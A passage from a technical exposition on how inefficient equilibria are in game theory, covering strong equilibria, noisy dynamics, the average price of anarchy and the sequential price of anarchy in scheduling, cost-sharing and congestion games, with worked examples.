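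To see why, let L be the load on the busiest machine in the optimal schedule. No job needs more than L on its fastest machine, and the fastest times of all the jobs add up to at most mL. A search starts at the busiest machine of a strong equilibrium, goes to the fastest machine for each job there, and repeats this from each machine it reaches until it finds no new ones. If every machine it reached had a load above mL, all the jobs on them would gain by moving together to their fastest machines. So at least one of these machines has a load of at most mL. Each step of the search lowers the load by at most L, since otherwise a job would gain by moving alone. The machine with load at most mL is at most m − 1 steps from the busiest one, so the busiest machine's load is at most mL + (m − 1)L = (2m − 1)L.

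Fiat, Kaplan and colleagues (2007), in *Strong Price of Anarchy for Machine Load Balancing*, later showed that the exact value is m. They also studied machines that differ only in speed, where coordination helps much less. The ordinary ratio grows in proportion to log m/log log m and the strong ratio to log m/(log log m)², so coordination lowers the ratio by a factor of order log log m, which grows very slowly with the number of machines.

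#### How large the groups must be

These guarantees assume that groups of any size can form. Suppose that 100 jobs each take 0.01 hours on their own machine and an hour on any other, and that each job is on the next one's machine, in a circle. All 100 would finish sooner if they moved to their own machines together. But if one job stayed, the job whose machine it occupies would gain nothing by moving and would stay too, and so on around the circle. Andelman and colleagues point out that in games of this kind, the ratio is unbounded unless groups can include as many jobs as there are machines, m. For n jobs and groups of up to k jobs, where k is at least m, Fiat and colleagues found that the ratio grows in proportion to m(n − m + 1)/(k − m + 1).

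Cost sharing has a similar problem. Suppose that a million players share a link that costs 1,000 when they could share one that costs 1. Each pays 0.001. If 1,000 of them switched, each would still pay 0.001, so no group of 1,000 or fewer has a reason to move, and the total cost stays at 1,000 times the optimum. Epstein and colleagues proved that when groups of up to k of the n players can move together, the worst ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is at least n/k and at most (n/k)·H(k). The upper bound is about 7,500 in this example.

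#### Games without a strong equilibrium

The main objection to strong equilibria is that many games have none. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both suspects to confess, and both would gain by switching to silence together.

Epstein and colleagues found the same conflict in fair cost sharing. In their network, each of two players must use a different link that costs 3. To complete the route, each can either take a private link for 2 or pay 1 to connect to the other player's required link and share it. Sharing adds 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 to a player's own cost, so both take the private link and pay 5. This is the only Nash equilibrium. It isn't strong, because each would pay only 4 if both shared. But sharing would not last without a binding agreement, because either player could switch back to the private link and pay 3.5. A weaker concept, coalition-proof equilibrium, ignores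 joint moves that some of the group would later undo.

Some classes of games always have a strong equilibrium. In fair cost sharing games where all players have the same start and destination, sharing the cheapest path is a strong equilibrium and also the optimum. In scheduling, Andelman and colleagues order schedules by the load on the busiest machine, then the second busiest, and so on. The lowest schedule in this order is always a strong equilibrium and is also optimal.

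The scheduling result depends on the requirement that every member of the group gains. Suppose that one machine runs two jobs of equal length and an identical machine runs a third. One of the pair could move to the other machine without being worse off, and the job it left behind would be better off. If a group may deviate whenever some members gain and none lose, this game has no strong equilibrium.

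In the network creation game where players care about the sum of their distances to other players, Andelman and colleagues proved that the total cost of any strong equilibrium is at most twice the optimum if a link costs 2 or more. But if a link costs between 1 and 2, games with six or more players generally have no strong equilibrium.

#### When coordination makes things worse

Joint moves can also destroy a good equilibrium. Epstein and colleagues change the four-player network so that players 3 and 4 have a joint alternative path, which costs 0.5, instead of one each. Players 1 and 2 still have private paths that cost 1 and 0.5. When everyone takes the shared path for 1.01, each pays 0.2525. Player 3 or 4 would pay 0.5 by leaving alone, so the optimum is now a Nash equilibrium and the price of stability is 1.

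If players 3 and 4 leave together, though, each pays 0.25. Player 2's share then rises to 0.505, which makes the private path cheaper, and once player 2 takes it, player 1 leaves too. Players 3 and 4 save 0.0025 each, while players 1 and 2 together pay almost 1 more. The only strong equilibrium costs 2, almost twice the optimum. With n players in the same construction, the ratio grows like log n.

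### Potential minimisers

Players who can only act alone may still escape a bad equilibrium if they sometimes make mistakes. In logit dynamics, a standard model of this, one randomly chosen player reconsiders at each step. The player picks each strategy with probability proportional to e^(−βc), where c is that strategy's cost given the others' current choices. If β is zero, the player chooses uniformly at random, and if β is large, they nearly always choose the lowest-cost strategy.

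When such players play a game with a potential function Φ, the long-run probability of each outcome s is proportional to e^(−βΦ(s)). If outcomes a and b differ only in one player's strategy, the change in that player's cost between them equals the change in potential. When that player reconsiders, a move from a to b is therefore e^(−β[Φ(b) − Φ(a)]) times as likely as a move from b to a. If outcomes have these long-run probabilities, moves in the two directions are equally frequent for every such pair, so the probabilities stay the same from one step to the next. As β grows, nearly all of the probability goes to the potential minimisers, the outcomes with the lowest potential.

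In the two-link game, the potential is about 29.3 when everyone uses the expensive link and 3.2 when everyone uses the cheap one. With β = 1, players all use the cheap link about 200 billion times as often as they all use the expensive one.

Asadpour and Saberi (2009), in *On the Inefficiency Ratio of Stable Equilibria in Congestion Games*, proposed measuring inefficiency at outcomes near the potential minimisers, since neither the worst nor the best equilibrium is necessarily the most likely. They found that this ratio is much better than the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games and in load balancing, and that noisy players reach these outcomes in polynomial time. They also suggested that adding a little noise to players' payoffs could improve the result.

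Load balancing on two identical machines is a simple example. Two jobs take 2 hours each and two take 1 hour each. Putting both long jobs on one machine, which then finishes after 4 hours, is an equilibrium because a long job that moved would still wait 4 hours. The optimum puts one long and one short job on each machine and finishes after 3 hours. The stable schedule here is the one with the lowest sum of squared loads, which is 16 + 4 = 20 at the bad equilibrium and 9 + 9 = 18 at the optimum, so noisy players favour the optimum. For any number of identical machines, the worst ratio for stable schedules is between 7/6 and 4/3, while the ratio for all pure equilibria can approach 2.

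#### The worst and the best minimiser

Disser and colleagues explain that Kawase and Makino defined two ratios because several outcomes may tie for the lowest potential. The potential-optimal price of anarchy compares the costliest of these outcomes with the optimum, and the potential-optimal price of stability compares the least costly. Since every potential minimiser is a Nash equilibrium, both ratios lie between the ordinary prices of stability and anarchy.

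In the original four-player network, the two ratios can differ as much as the H(k) bound allows. If the shared path costs exactly 1, the potential is 25/12 when everyone shares it and stays the same as players 4, 3, 2 and 1 leave in turn. The optimum and the outcome in which everyone takes a private path both minimise the potential, so the ratios are 1 and 25/12. If the shared path costs 0.99, only the optimum minimises the potential, and if it costs 1.01, only the outcome with all private paths does.

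| Class of games | All pure equilibria | Worst potential minimiser | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic congestion games, affine costs | 2.5 | 1.577 | 1.577 |
| Fair cost sharing, one-way links | n | H(n) | H(n) |
| Fair cost sharing, two-way links, broadcast | n | Between orders √(log log n) and √(log n) | Constant |

The first two rows follow from the proofs of the price of stability, which bound the cost of every minimiser of the potential. In these classes, noisy players have the same worst-case guarantee as players whom a coordinator leads to the best equilibrium. Kawase and Makino showed that noisy players can do worse than that in broadcast games, which have a player at every node of the network. In the three-player network of Disser and colleagues, noisy players would leave an optimal equilibrium for one that costs 1.634 times as much.

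Players who choose individually, with some noise, sometimes do better than players who can form groups. In the network where players 3 and 4 have a joint alternative, the potential is about 2.10 at the optimum and 2.25 at the strong equilibrium. Logit players with a large β would therefore spend most of their time at the optimum, although it isn't a strong equilibrium. Groups of players who keep agreements would end up at the strong equilibrium and pay almost twice as much.

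#### Finding a minimiser

Every finite game with a potential function has an outcome that minimises the potential, but finding one can be hard. In the earlier taxi example, the players come from three equal groups, and each taxi costs 3 and has one seat for a particular player from each group. A full taxi adds 5.5 to the potential, or about 1.83 per passenger. A taxi with two passengers adds 2.25 per passenger, and one with a single passenger adds 3. The lowest potential is therefore 1.83 per player exactly when some set of taxis can carry everyone with no empty seats, and deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard.

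Other congestion games are easier. *Potential Function Minimizers of Combinatorial Congestion Games* (Kleer and Schäfer, 2017) gives two conditions on the players' combined strategies that suffice for its results on efficiency and computation. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues, 2024) classifies the problem's difficulty by how many resources a player can use at once and whether the players have the same strategies.

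Noisy players don't have to compute the minimum, but they may need a long time to reach it. Suppose the cheap link in the two-link game costs 2. The first player to leave the expensive link then pays 1 more. With β = 10, a player who reconsiders makes this mistake about once in 22,000 times, and with β = 20, about once in 485 million. Reducing the noise keeps players closer to the minimisers once they arrive, but also makes them slower to leave other equilibria.

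### Stochastically stable states

Logit players rarely make mistakes that leave them much worse off. In other models, a player who errs picks any strategy at random, however bad, which may change the likely outcomes. An outcome is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time players spend there does not approach zero as the probability of a mistake does.

Chung, Ligett and colleagues, in *The Price of Stochastic Anarchy*, divide the cost of the worst stable outcome by the optimal cost. In their model, each player remembers a fixed number of recent rounds, samples some of them, and imitates whichever of their own actions had the lowest cost in the sample. Occasionally, a player makes a mistake and chooses at random instead. Without mistakes, the players would eventually repeat the same outcome forever. The stable outcomes are the repeated ones that take the fewest mistakes overall to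 reach from the others.

Suppose that two jobs each take 0.01 hours on their own machine and an hour on the other's, and that both are on the wrong machine. If both players err in the same round and swap machines, each has a cost of 0.01. They remember this as their best result and can go on repeating it without further mistakes. Returning to the bad outcome is harder, because no other outcome is as good for either player as the new one. A player would have to forget the good result, or at least miss it in a sample, which takes as many mistakes as a sample has rounds. With samples of more than two rounds, only the good outcome is stochastically stable.

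Chung and colleagues proved that for two jobs and two machines, the price of stochastic anarchy is at most 2, although the ordinary price of anarchy is unbounded. Their upper bound for n jobs and m machines grows exponentially. For four jobs and four machines, it is 37,156, while the worst example they give has a ratio of about 5. They conjecture that the true value grows only in proportion to m, like the strong price of anarchy.

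#### How mistakes can lead away from the optimum

Another of their examples, with a ratio of almost 4, shows that imitators can also leave a good equilibrium. In the optimal schedule, each of four players uses a separate machine at a cost of 1. As in the table, the small differences between costs are multiples of 0.01.

| Machines used by players 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Their costs | Busiest machine |
|---|---|---|
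| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 0.99, 1.98, 1, 1 | 1.98 |
| 2, 3, 1, 4 | 0.99, 1.97, 2.96, 1 | 2.96 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.99, 1.97, 2.95, 3.94 | 3.94 |

Each row is a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 would run slightly faster on machine 2, but player 2 normally occupies it. If both make a mistake at the same time, player 1 finds machine 2 empty, has a cost of 0.99 and wants to stay. Player 2 then returns and shares the machine, at a cost of 1.99. With one more mistake, player 2 tries machine 1 and finds that its cost there is only 1.98. In the same way, player 2 later displaces player 3, who then displaces player 4.

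No step in this sequence requires more than two simultaneous mistakes, and leaving any of these equilibria requires at least two. Chung and colleagues show that the last equilibrium is therefore stochastically stable, although it costs almost four times the optimum. It is also a strong equilibrium. Player 1 already has the lowest cost available and would not join any group that moves. Player 2 therefore can't do better by moving, and neither can players 3 and 4.

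#### Slow convergence

Stochastic stability describes behaviour over an unlimited time. Paes Leme and colleagues object that this is a poor prediction for games in which players take too long to reach that behaviour. They cite a result by Balcan and colleagues that in some machine cost-sharing games, no noisy dynamics can bring the ratio below n/log n in a polynomial number of steps. For a million players, n/log n is about 72,000 with natural logarithms, compared with an ordinary price of anarchy of a million.

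A small example shows why progress can be so slow. Each of 1,000 players has a private machine that costs 1, and everyone can also use any of 1,000 common machines that cost 7 each. The players pay 1,000 in total if they all use their private machines, but only 7 if they all share one common machine. A player gains by moving to a common machine only if at least seven others are already there. Suppose that in each round, each player has a 1% chance of picking a machine at random. About ten players do so in a typical round, and seven of them land on the same common machine about once in 500 trillion rounds.

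The objection doesn't apply equally to every game, since Asadpour and Saberi proved fast convergence in the games they studied. Chung and colleagues say they use imitation to compare the stability of equilibria, not as a fast way to reach one. That is a reasonable use of the model, but a network operator can't use it to predict what users will do this year.

### The average price of anarchy

Strong equilibrium and the two noise-based refinements either count an equilibrium in full or leave it out. In 2016, Panageas and Piliouras proposed weighting each equilibrium by the size of its basin of attraction. Their measure, the average price of anarchy, is the expected cost of the equilibrium that players reach by gradual learning from a random starting point, divided by the optimal cost.

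*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* applies this measure to the family of two-player games in which one equilibrium costs each player w and the other costs each player 1. The ordinary price of anarchy in these games is w, which has no upper limit, but the average is at most 2 if the starting probabilities are uniformly random.

The average stays low because the basin of the bad equilibrium shrinks as w grows. A player who leaves the bad equilibrium alone loses 1, but a player who leaves the good one alone loses w. As a result, players prefer their part in the bad equilibrium only if they expect the other player to choose theirs with a probability above w/(w + 1). When w is 99, that is 99 per cent. For players who follow the replicator dynamic, the basins have these sizes:

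| w, the ordinary price of anarchy | Starting points that lead to the bad equilibrium | Average price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 1.26 |
| 3 | 16% | 1.32 |
| 9 | 3% | 1.24 |
| 99 | 0.03% | 1.03 |

In a second family, both pure equilibria are optimal and only the mixed equilibrium is bad. The ordinary price of anarchy is again unbounded, but gradual learners almost never end at the mixed equilibrium, so the average price of anarchy is exactly 1. This holds for any starting distribution with a probability density, not just a uniform one.

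Subtracting a constant from every cost in the first family can still make the average ratio arbitrarily large. Piliouras and colleagues conclude that no bound on the average ratio holds for all affine congestion games once negative intercepts are allowed, so an analyst has to evaluate each game separately.

An average can also hide a rare but very bad outcome. With w = 99, the average is 1.03, but about one group in 3,000 ends up at 99 times the optimum. If the game models a city's power supply, a planner may care more about that rare case than about the average.

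### Choosing between the refinements

| Outcomes counted | Do they exist? | Finding them | Behaviour assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong equilibria | Not in every game | Checking an outcome can involve every possible group | Players form groups and act together |
| Potential minimisers | In every finite game with a potential function | NP-hard in fair cost sharing | Players seldom make costly mistakes and play for long enough |
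| Stochastically stable states | In every finite game | The general method compares all repeated outcomes | Players imitate their own successes and sometimes choose at random |
| Equilibria weighted by basin | Only useful if learning settles from almost every start | Simulation gives an estimate | Players learn gradually from a random start |

Exact calculation is difficult even for moderately large games. Twenty players can form more than a million groups, any of which might upset an equilibrium. Twenty jobs on four machines have about 1.1 trillion possible schedules, and imitators could repeat any of them forever. The average price of anarchy is easier to estimate, because a researcher can run the learning process from many random starts. Observing rare outcomes still takes many runs, and the estimate depends on the assumed starting distribution.

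The refinements assume more about behaviour than the worst-case bounds do, and those extra assumptions need their own evidence. Ten firms that share an expensive cable could meet, sign a contract and switch together, so strong equilibrium is a sensible model for them. A million drivers can't do that, but they do experiment with new routes, so a model with noise suits them better, provided they experiment often enough to leave a bad equilibrium before the road network changes. If the firms can't sign a contract and seldom review their choice of cable, none of the four refinements justifies ignoring the equilibrium they are already in.

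## Sequential play: when moving in turn helps and when it hurts

At the bad equilibrium of the two-link game, everybody uses the expensive link because no player can get the others to switch to the cheap one. An early mover could do so if the players chose one after another. Paes Leme and colleagues therefore proposed in 2012 studying games in which players take turns and look ahead, to exclude unreasonable equilibria without assuming group agreements, random mistakes or a central authority. Taking turns helps in some games, but in others it leads to outcomes far worse than any Nash equilibrium.

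### Backward induction

In the sequential version of a game, players move once each in a fixed order. Every player sees the earlier choices and knows everyone's options and costs. A strategy specifies a choice for every possible combination of earlier moves. If ten players each choose one of two links, the last player's strategy has to cover 512 combinations.

The plans form a subgame perfect equilibrium if, from every point the game could reach, no player can gain by changing only their own plan. This rules out empty threats, because no plan can include a reply that would be against the player's own interest when the time came.

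Backward induction finds such an equilibrium. We first work out the last player's best reply to every combination of earlier choices. The second-to-last player can predict that reply, so we can work out their best choice too, and so on back to player 1. The method always produces an equilibrium, and there is only one if no player ever faces a tie.

The sequential price of anarchy is the cost of the worst subgame perfect outcome, over all possible orders of moves, divided by the optimal cost.

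Suppose that the two-link game has three players and that the links cost 1.1 and 3. The simultaneous price of anarchy is then 3/1.1, or about 2.7. If the players move in turn, player 3 chooses as follows:

| Players 1 and 2 | Player 3 pays on the cheap link | Player 3 pays on the expensive link | Player 3 chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the cheap link | 0.37 | 3 | Cheap |
| One on each link | 0.55 | 1.50 | Cheap |
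| Both on the expensive link | 1.10 | 1 | Expensive |

Suppose player 1 has taken the expensive link. If player 2 takes it too, player 3 will follow and each will pay 1. If player 2 takes the cheap link instead, player 3 will join and they will pay only 0.55 each, so player 2 takes the cheap link. Player 2 also takes the cheap link if player 1 has taken it, since the alternative is to pay 3 alone.

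Player 1 can therefore predict that the others will take the cheap link whatever player 1 does. Choosing it costs player 1 about 0.37, while choosing the expensive link would cost 3. All three players choose the cheap link, so the sequential price of anarchy is 1.

### The greedy theorem for machine cost sharing

The same reasoning works in machine cost sharing, where a greedy algorithm finds a good equilibrium by repeatedly opening the machine with the lowest cost per unassigned player. Paes Leme and colleagues assume that costs are generic, meaning that no two machines ever cost the same per user, whatever their numbers of users. They prove that the sequential game then has only one subgame perfect outcome, the one the greedy algorithm finds.

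To see why, let r be the machine that the algorithm opens first, and let N be the group of players who can use it. If the whole group shares r, each member pays the lowest amount that any player could pay in the game. So if all the other members of N have chosen r, the last member to move pays this minimum by choosing r and more by choosing anything else.

The member of N who moves just before can foresee this. If the earlier members have chosen r, this player secures the minimum by choosing r too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier member, back to the first, so all of N chooses r regardless of what players outside N do. Once these players' choices are settled, the same argument applies to the next machine the algorithm opens.

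The comparison with the optimum works as it does for strong equilibria and gives the same bound, but the players don't need to act in groups. If a machine of cost c serves m players in the optimal plan, the first of those players to be assigned by the algorithm pays at most c/m, because all m could still share that machine. The next pays at most c/(m − 1), and so on, so the worst ratio falls from n to H(n).

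This result depends on foresight. In the earlier example with 100 players, where a private machine costs 1 and a shared one 1.01, players who take the cheapest option on arrival pay 99 times the optimum in total. Players who look ahead all choose the shared machine, because splitting its cost 100 ways gives each of them the lowest cost possible in the game.

Moving in turn doesn't help in the four-player network or its larger versions, so the bound of H(n) is exact. The greedy algorithm opens player 4's private path first, because it costs slightly less than a quarter of the shared path, and then opens the other private paths.

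The greedy outcome is the same for every order of moves, and the players don't need to know the order. It is also a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because any player could have been the last to move, and the last player always gives a best reply to the others' choices. For fair cost sharing on general networks, Paes Leme and colleagues expect a similar improvement but have not proved one.

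### Consensus and cut games

In the consensus game that Paes Leme and colleagues study, each player chooses red or blue, and each pair of players has a weight that both incur as a cost if their choices differ. If all the weights are positive, the sequential outcome is always optimal. If everyone before the last player has chosen red, the last player also chooses red, for a cost of zero. The second-to-last player can predict this, and so also chooses red if everyone earlier has. The same reasoning applies to each earlier player after the first, so everyone copies player 1 and no one incurs a cost.

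Cut games reverse the incentives, since players earn their payoff from links to players with the other colour. The sequential ratio is at most 4. Each player can choose a colour that guarantees them at least half the total weight of their links to earlier players, because later moves can only add to their payoff. The payoffs therefore sum to at least half the network's total weight. Each link between different colours counts towards two players' payoffs, so these links carry at least a quarter of the total weight, and the optimum can't exceed the total.

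Cut games have a price of anarchy of 2 when players move simultaneously. Paes Leme and colleagues found a four-player sequential game whose ratio approaches 2, so moving in turn does not improve the guarantee. They conjecture that the sequential price of anarchy is also exactly 2.

### Scheduling on unrelated machines

In scheduling on unrelated machines, the price of anarchy is unbounded when players move simultaneously, because two players can each be stuck on the machine that suits the other's job. If they move in turn, player 1 takes the machine that suits their own job, and player 2 then does the same.

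For n jobs and m machines, Paes Leme and colleagues proved an upper bound of order m·2ⁿ and a lower bound of n. The proof of the upper bound starts from the fact that the jobs' shortest times add up to at most m times the optimum. Each player could choose the machine that runs their job fastest, so they finish no later on the machine they actually choose. But the finishing time on the fastest machine already allows for time that later jobs might add, and those jobs may add as much again after the player has moved, so the bound doubles with each player.

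Bilò, Flammini, Monaco and Moscardelli later showed that the worst ratio is at most 2ⁿ and at least 2^Ω(√n), which means 2 raised to a power that grows at least in proportion to √n. Their bad examples need a growing number of machines. For two machines, Hassin and Yovel had found a ratio of 3 and conjectured that it was the worst possible. *Sequential Solutions in Machine Scheduling Games* (Giessler, Mamageishvili and colleagues, 2016) disproved this with a five-job example. In the version below, indifferent players choose machine 1.

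| Job | Hours on machine 1 | Hours on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.89 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1.91 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1.92 | 0.98 |

The optimal schedule puts jobs 2, 3 and 4 on machine 1 and jobs 1 and 5 on machine 2, so everything finishes within an hour. But player 1, whose job would take 36 seconds on machine 2, chooses to run it for nearly three hours on machine 1.

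If player 1 chose machine 2, players 2 and 5 would choose it too, and it would run for 2.90 hours. Player 2 would do this because on machine 1 it would end up with jobs 4 and 5, for a total of 2.91 hours. Player 1 therefore faces 2.90 hours on either machine, since job 3 would run on machine 1 too. The tie-breaking rule sends job 1 to machine 1. Jobs 2, 4 and 5 then go to machine 2, which runs for 3.87 hours. The ratio approaches 4 as the small times shrink, and Giessler and colleagues note that slightly different numbers remove the ties.

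They extended the example to show that the ratio on two machines grows at least linearly with the number of jobs. Chen and Xu (2020), in *The curse of rationality in sequential scheduling games*, cite a matching upper bound. They also point out that players must make very long calculations to reach the bad outcomes. In the five-job example, players who took the machine with the lower resulting load would finish in 1.94 hours, half the time perfectly rational players need.

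| Later players that each player considers | Worst ratio on two machines |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| The next one | 2 |
| The next k | At most of order k² |
| All | Of order n |

On m machines, the ratio is m for players who ignore the future and also for players who look ahead but assume that every later job will go to the machine that runs it fastest.

Giessler and colleagues also asked how much an authority could achieve by deciding who moves when. On two machines, there is always a fixed order that keeps the ratio to at most n/2 + 1. If the authority can pick each player after seeing the previous choices, it can always reach the optimum. On three machines, the ratio can still be 3/2 even if the authority picks players this way. In the simultaneous game, by contrast, some optimal schedule is always an equilibrium.

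Sequential scheduling has a much better worst case when the machines are identical. *Price of Anarchy of Multi-Stage Machine Scheduling Games* (2025) cites Hassin and Yovel's result that the sequential price of anarchy is then 2 − 1/m for m machines.

### Affine congestion games with few players

In atomic congestion games with affine costs, taking turns helps two or three players but can hurt four.

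| Players | Simultaneous price of anarchy | Sequential price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.65 |

*The sequential price of anarchy for affine congestion games with few players* (de Jong and Uetz, 2019) gives the exact values for two and three players. De Jong and Uetz had earlier conjectured that the sequential ratio stays below 5/2 for any number of players, but the value for four players contradicts this. *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* (van den Bosse, Uetz and Walter, 2022) cites that value from van den Bosse's thesis.

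In an example from de Jong and Uetz, two players come close to a ratio of 1.5. Each user of a resource incurs a cost equal to the number of users multiplied by 1 for resource A, 0.99 for B, and 1.97 for C. Player 1 can use A or B, and player 2 can use B or C. Player 1 moves first and takes B, which saves 0.01 over A. Sharing B would cost player 2 1.98, so player 2 takes C for 1.97. The total cost is 2.96, compared with 1.99 if player 1 had taken A and player 2 had taken B.

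To find the three-player value, de Jong and Uetz proved that a worst case needs only 12 strategies, with two for player 1, three for player 2 and seven for player 3. These are the players' strategies in the optimal outcome and their replies to the relevant earlier moves. Resources that belong to exactly the same strategies can count as one, which leaves at most 4,095 resources. De Jong and Uetz then used a linear program to find the costs that maximize the ratio. A fourth player would add 43 strategies and raise the number of possible resources to about 36 quadrillion.

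Van den Bosse and colleagues show that when two players differ in size, moving in turn always improves the worst ratio, but by less as the difference grows. In one of their two models, all users of a resource incur the same cost, which depends on their total size. In that model, the ratio falls from 2.08 to 1.91 if player 1 is 10 times as large as player 2, and from 2.01 to 1.99 if player 1 is 100 times as large.

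### A detour that keeps others away

Correa, de Jong and colleagues (2019), in *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing*, studied networks in which all players have the same start and destination and costs are proportional to the number of users. They proved that the simultaneous price of anarchy with n players is (5n − 2)/(2n + 1), the same as for all affine congestion games in which players have identical strategy sets. With two players, the simultaneous price of anarchy is 8/5 and the sequential price of anarchy is 7/5.

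Their two-player example is a network in which player 1 makes an apparently pointless detour. It contains these roads:

- An access road leads from the start to a junction and costs each user 1 times the number of users. A second access road costs about twice as much.
- From the junction, a north road and a south road lead towards the destination, and each costs 1 times the number of users. A player who takes only one of them pays a further 0.01 for a connecting road. A free link also lets a player take the north road and then the south road.
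- A direct road from start to destination costs 4 times the number of users.

| Player 1 takes the access road and then | Player 2's best reply | Player 1 pays | Player 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The north road | The same access road, then the south road | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| The north road and the south road | The direct road | 3.00 | 4.00 |

If player 1 takes only the north road, player 2 can avoid it by going south, but will share the access road and double its cost to player 1. If player 1 takes both the north and south roads, player 2 would have to share one of them as well as the access road. Going through the junction would then cost player 2 at least 4.01, so player 2 chooses the direct road. Player 1 pays for an extra road but has the access road to itself. The total cost is 7, compared with about 5 at the optimum, where the players use different access roads and then go separate ways.

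This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. If player 2's choice of the direct road were fixed, player 1 could drop the detour and lower its cost from 3 to 2.01. Player 1 takes the detour only because player 2 moves later and would join player 1 on the shorter route. A bound on the cost of Nash equilibria therefore does not limit the cost of sequential outcomes.

The detour also makes the game hard to solve. In another of their constructions, player 1 has to pass through every junction to keep the later players away, and the lowest-cost route visits each junction exactly once. Deciding whether such a route exists is NP-hard, and so is computing a subgame perfect outcome, even with two players. A pure Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, by contrast, is easy to find.

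### Threats that make the ratio unbounded

With many players, such reactions can keep everyone on wasteful routes. Correa and colleagues prove that the sequential price of anarchy then has no upper limit, even though all players have the same start and destination.

The network for a ratio close to 4 has four consecutive stages. Each stage has many parallel roads, and each road's cost to a user is 1/4 times the number of players using it. Zero-cost links let a player take several roads in the same stage, one after another, although this brings them no closer to the destination. There are slightly more players than roads in each stage. In the optimal plan, every player takes one road per stage, and most players share no road, so their total cost is 1.

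In the bad equilibrium, most players travel in pairs. The first player in each pair takes two empty roads in every stage, and the next player copies the whole route. Each player in the pair therefore uses eight roads with two users each and has a cost of 8 × 2 × 1/4 = 4.

The later players' plans include a punishment that cancels the large saving a player might expect from taking only one road per stage. Each of the next 12 players joins the deviator's road in one stage, until that road has four users in every stage. The deviator's cost is then 1 per stage and 4 in total, so deviating gains nothing.

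This threat works only if the punishers have a reason to carry it out. A punisher has a cost of 1 in the stage with the crowded road and 1/4 in each of the other three, where they take empty roads, for a total of 1.75. Anyone who refuses to punish has a total cost of at least 2, because the last players to move plan to choose the roads of players who have broken the rules. These last players have to share because there aren't enough roads for everyone, and they don't care whose road they share.

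With 304 players the ratio is 3, and it approaches 4 as the number of players grows. Using more stages and larger groups can make the ratio arbitrarily large. Correa and colleagues show that the worst ratio for n players grows at least in proportion to √n and never exceeds n, but they leave open how close to n it gets. They concede that the construction may seem unrealistic and say they mainly wanted to show that such an outcome is possible.

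### The role of ties

The punishment depends on indifferent players happening to choose what hurts the deviator. The same game also has a subgame perfect equilibrium with an optimal outcome, and Correa and colleagues say the bad equilibrium relies crucially on how players break ties.

Groenland and Schäfer (2018) give a small example in *The Curse of Ties in Congestion Games with Limited Lookahead*. Two people can travel by metro, which takes 6 minutes, or cycle and then walk. There is only one bike, which takes 3 minutes with one rider and 5 with two. The walk takes 1 minute by the short path and 2 by the long path.

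If player 1 takes the bike, player 2 needs 6 minutes whether they take the metro or share the bike and walk the short path. Suppose player 2 plans to take the metro if player 1 walks the long path and to share the bike otherwise. Player 1 then needs 5 minutes by the long path and 6 by the short one, so they take the long path. To play this equilibrium, player 1 has to guess what player 2 will do when player 2 has no preference.

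Ties can also undo the positive results. According to Correa and colleagues, Bilò, Flammini, Monaco and Moscardelli showed that the worst ratio for machine cost sharing grows in proportion to n if ties are possible, so the bound of H(n) needs generic costs. In a consensus game with ties, player 3 might care about matching both others, but more about matching player 2, while players 1 and 2 don't care about matching each other. Player 3 will then copy player 2, so player 2 has no cost with either colour. If player 2 always picks the colour that player 1 did not, player 1 can't avoid a mismatch with player 3. Groenland and Schäfer prove that the outcome is optimal again if all players break ties in favour of the same colour.

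Removing ties gives a much better guarantee for some networks. Groenland and Schäfer consider extension-parallel networks, which are built from single roads by placing networks side by side and adding roads in series, one at a time. If all players have the same start and destination and never face a tie, the subgame perfect outcomes on these networks are exactly the Nash equilibria. With affine costs, their results imply a ratio of at most 4/3.

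However, losses can occur even without ties. The 0.01 charges in the detour example remove every tie that matters, but the ratio is about 1.39. De Jong and Uetz's two-player example doesn't need ties either. Correa and colleagues leave open whether the ratio stays bounded in all symmetric congestion games without ties.

### How far ahead players can look

Perfect foresight requires a great deal of computation. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that finding a subgame perfect outcome is PSPACE-complete, both for scheduling on unrelated machines and for congestion games in general. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may take impractically long. Computer scientists generally believe that its hardest problems are harder than those in NP. In the proof, jobs act like the logic gates of a circuit, and players take turns setting the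 circuit's inputs, some trying to make its output true and others false.

Players also need to know who will move after them, those players' options, and what each option would cost them. Groenland and Schäfer argue that people often know this only about the next few players, citing experiments in which people looked some steps ahead but not to the end of the game. They therefore study players who consider a limited number of later moves.

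Looking further ahead can help in cost sharing. Suppose that 100 firms each choose between two cables. One costs 10 in total, and the other costs 1 plus 1 per user. If each firm considers itself and at most seven later firms, the second cable looks better, since eight users would pay 1.125 each instead of 1.25. All 100 firms choose it and together pay 101. Firms that consider at least nine later firms choose the first cable and together pay 10. Groenland and Schäfer prove that in games of this form, where all players have the same options and there are no ties, more foresight never raises the worst ratio.

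On extension-parallel networks without ties, players reach a Nash equilibrium with the same total cost however far they look ahead. Foresight only affects who gets the better routes, and player 1 is sure of the lowest cost only with full foresight. On series-parallel networks, a wider class that can have several alternatives at each of several stages, players with no foresight always reach a potential minimiser if they have the same start and destination. With affine costs, the total cost of a potential minimiser is at most 4/3 times the optimum.

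### Which games gain and which lose

| Game | Worst simultaneous ratio | Worst sequential ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Machine cost sharing, no ties | n | H(n) |
| Consensus, all weights positive | Unbounded | 1 |
| Bidding for public projects | Up to n − 1 | 1 |
| Scheduling, two unrelated machines | Unbounded | Of order n |
| Routing with one start and destination, linear costs | (5n − 2)/(2n + 1) | At least of order √n |
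| Sharing m buses, sum of journeys | About 2n/m | 2n − 1 |

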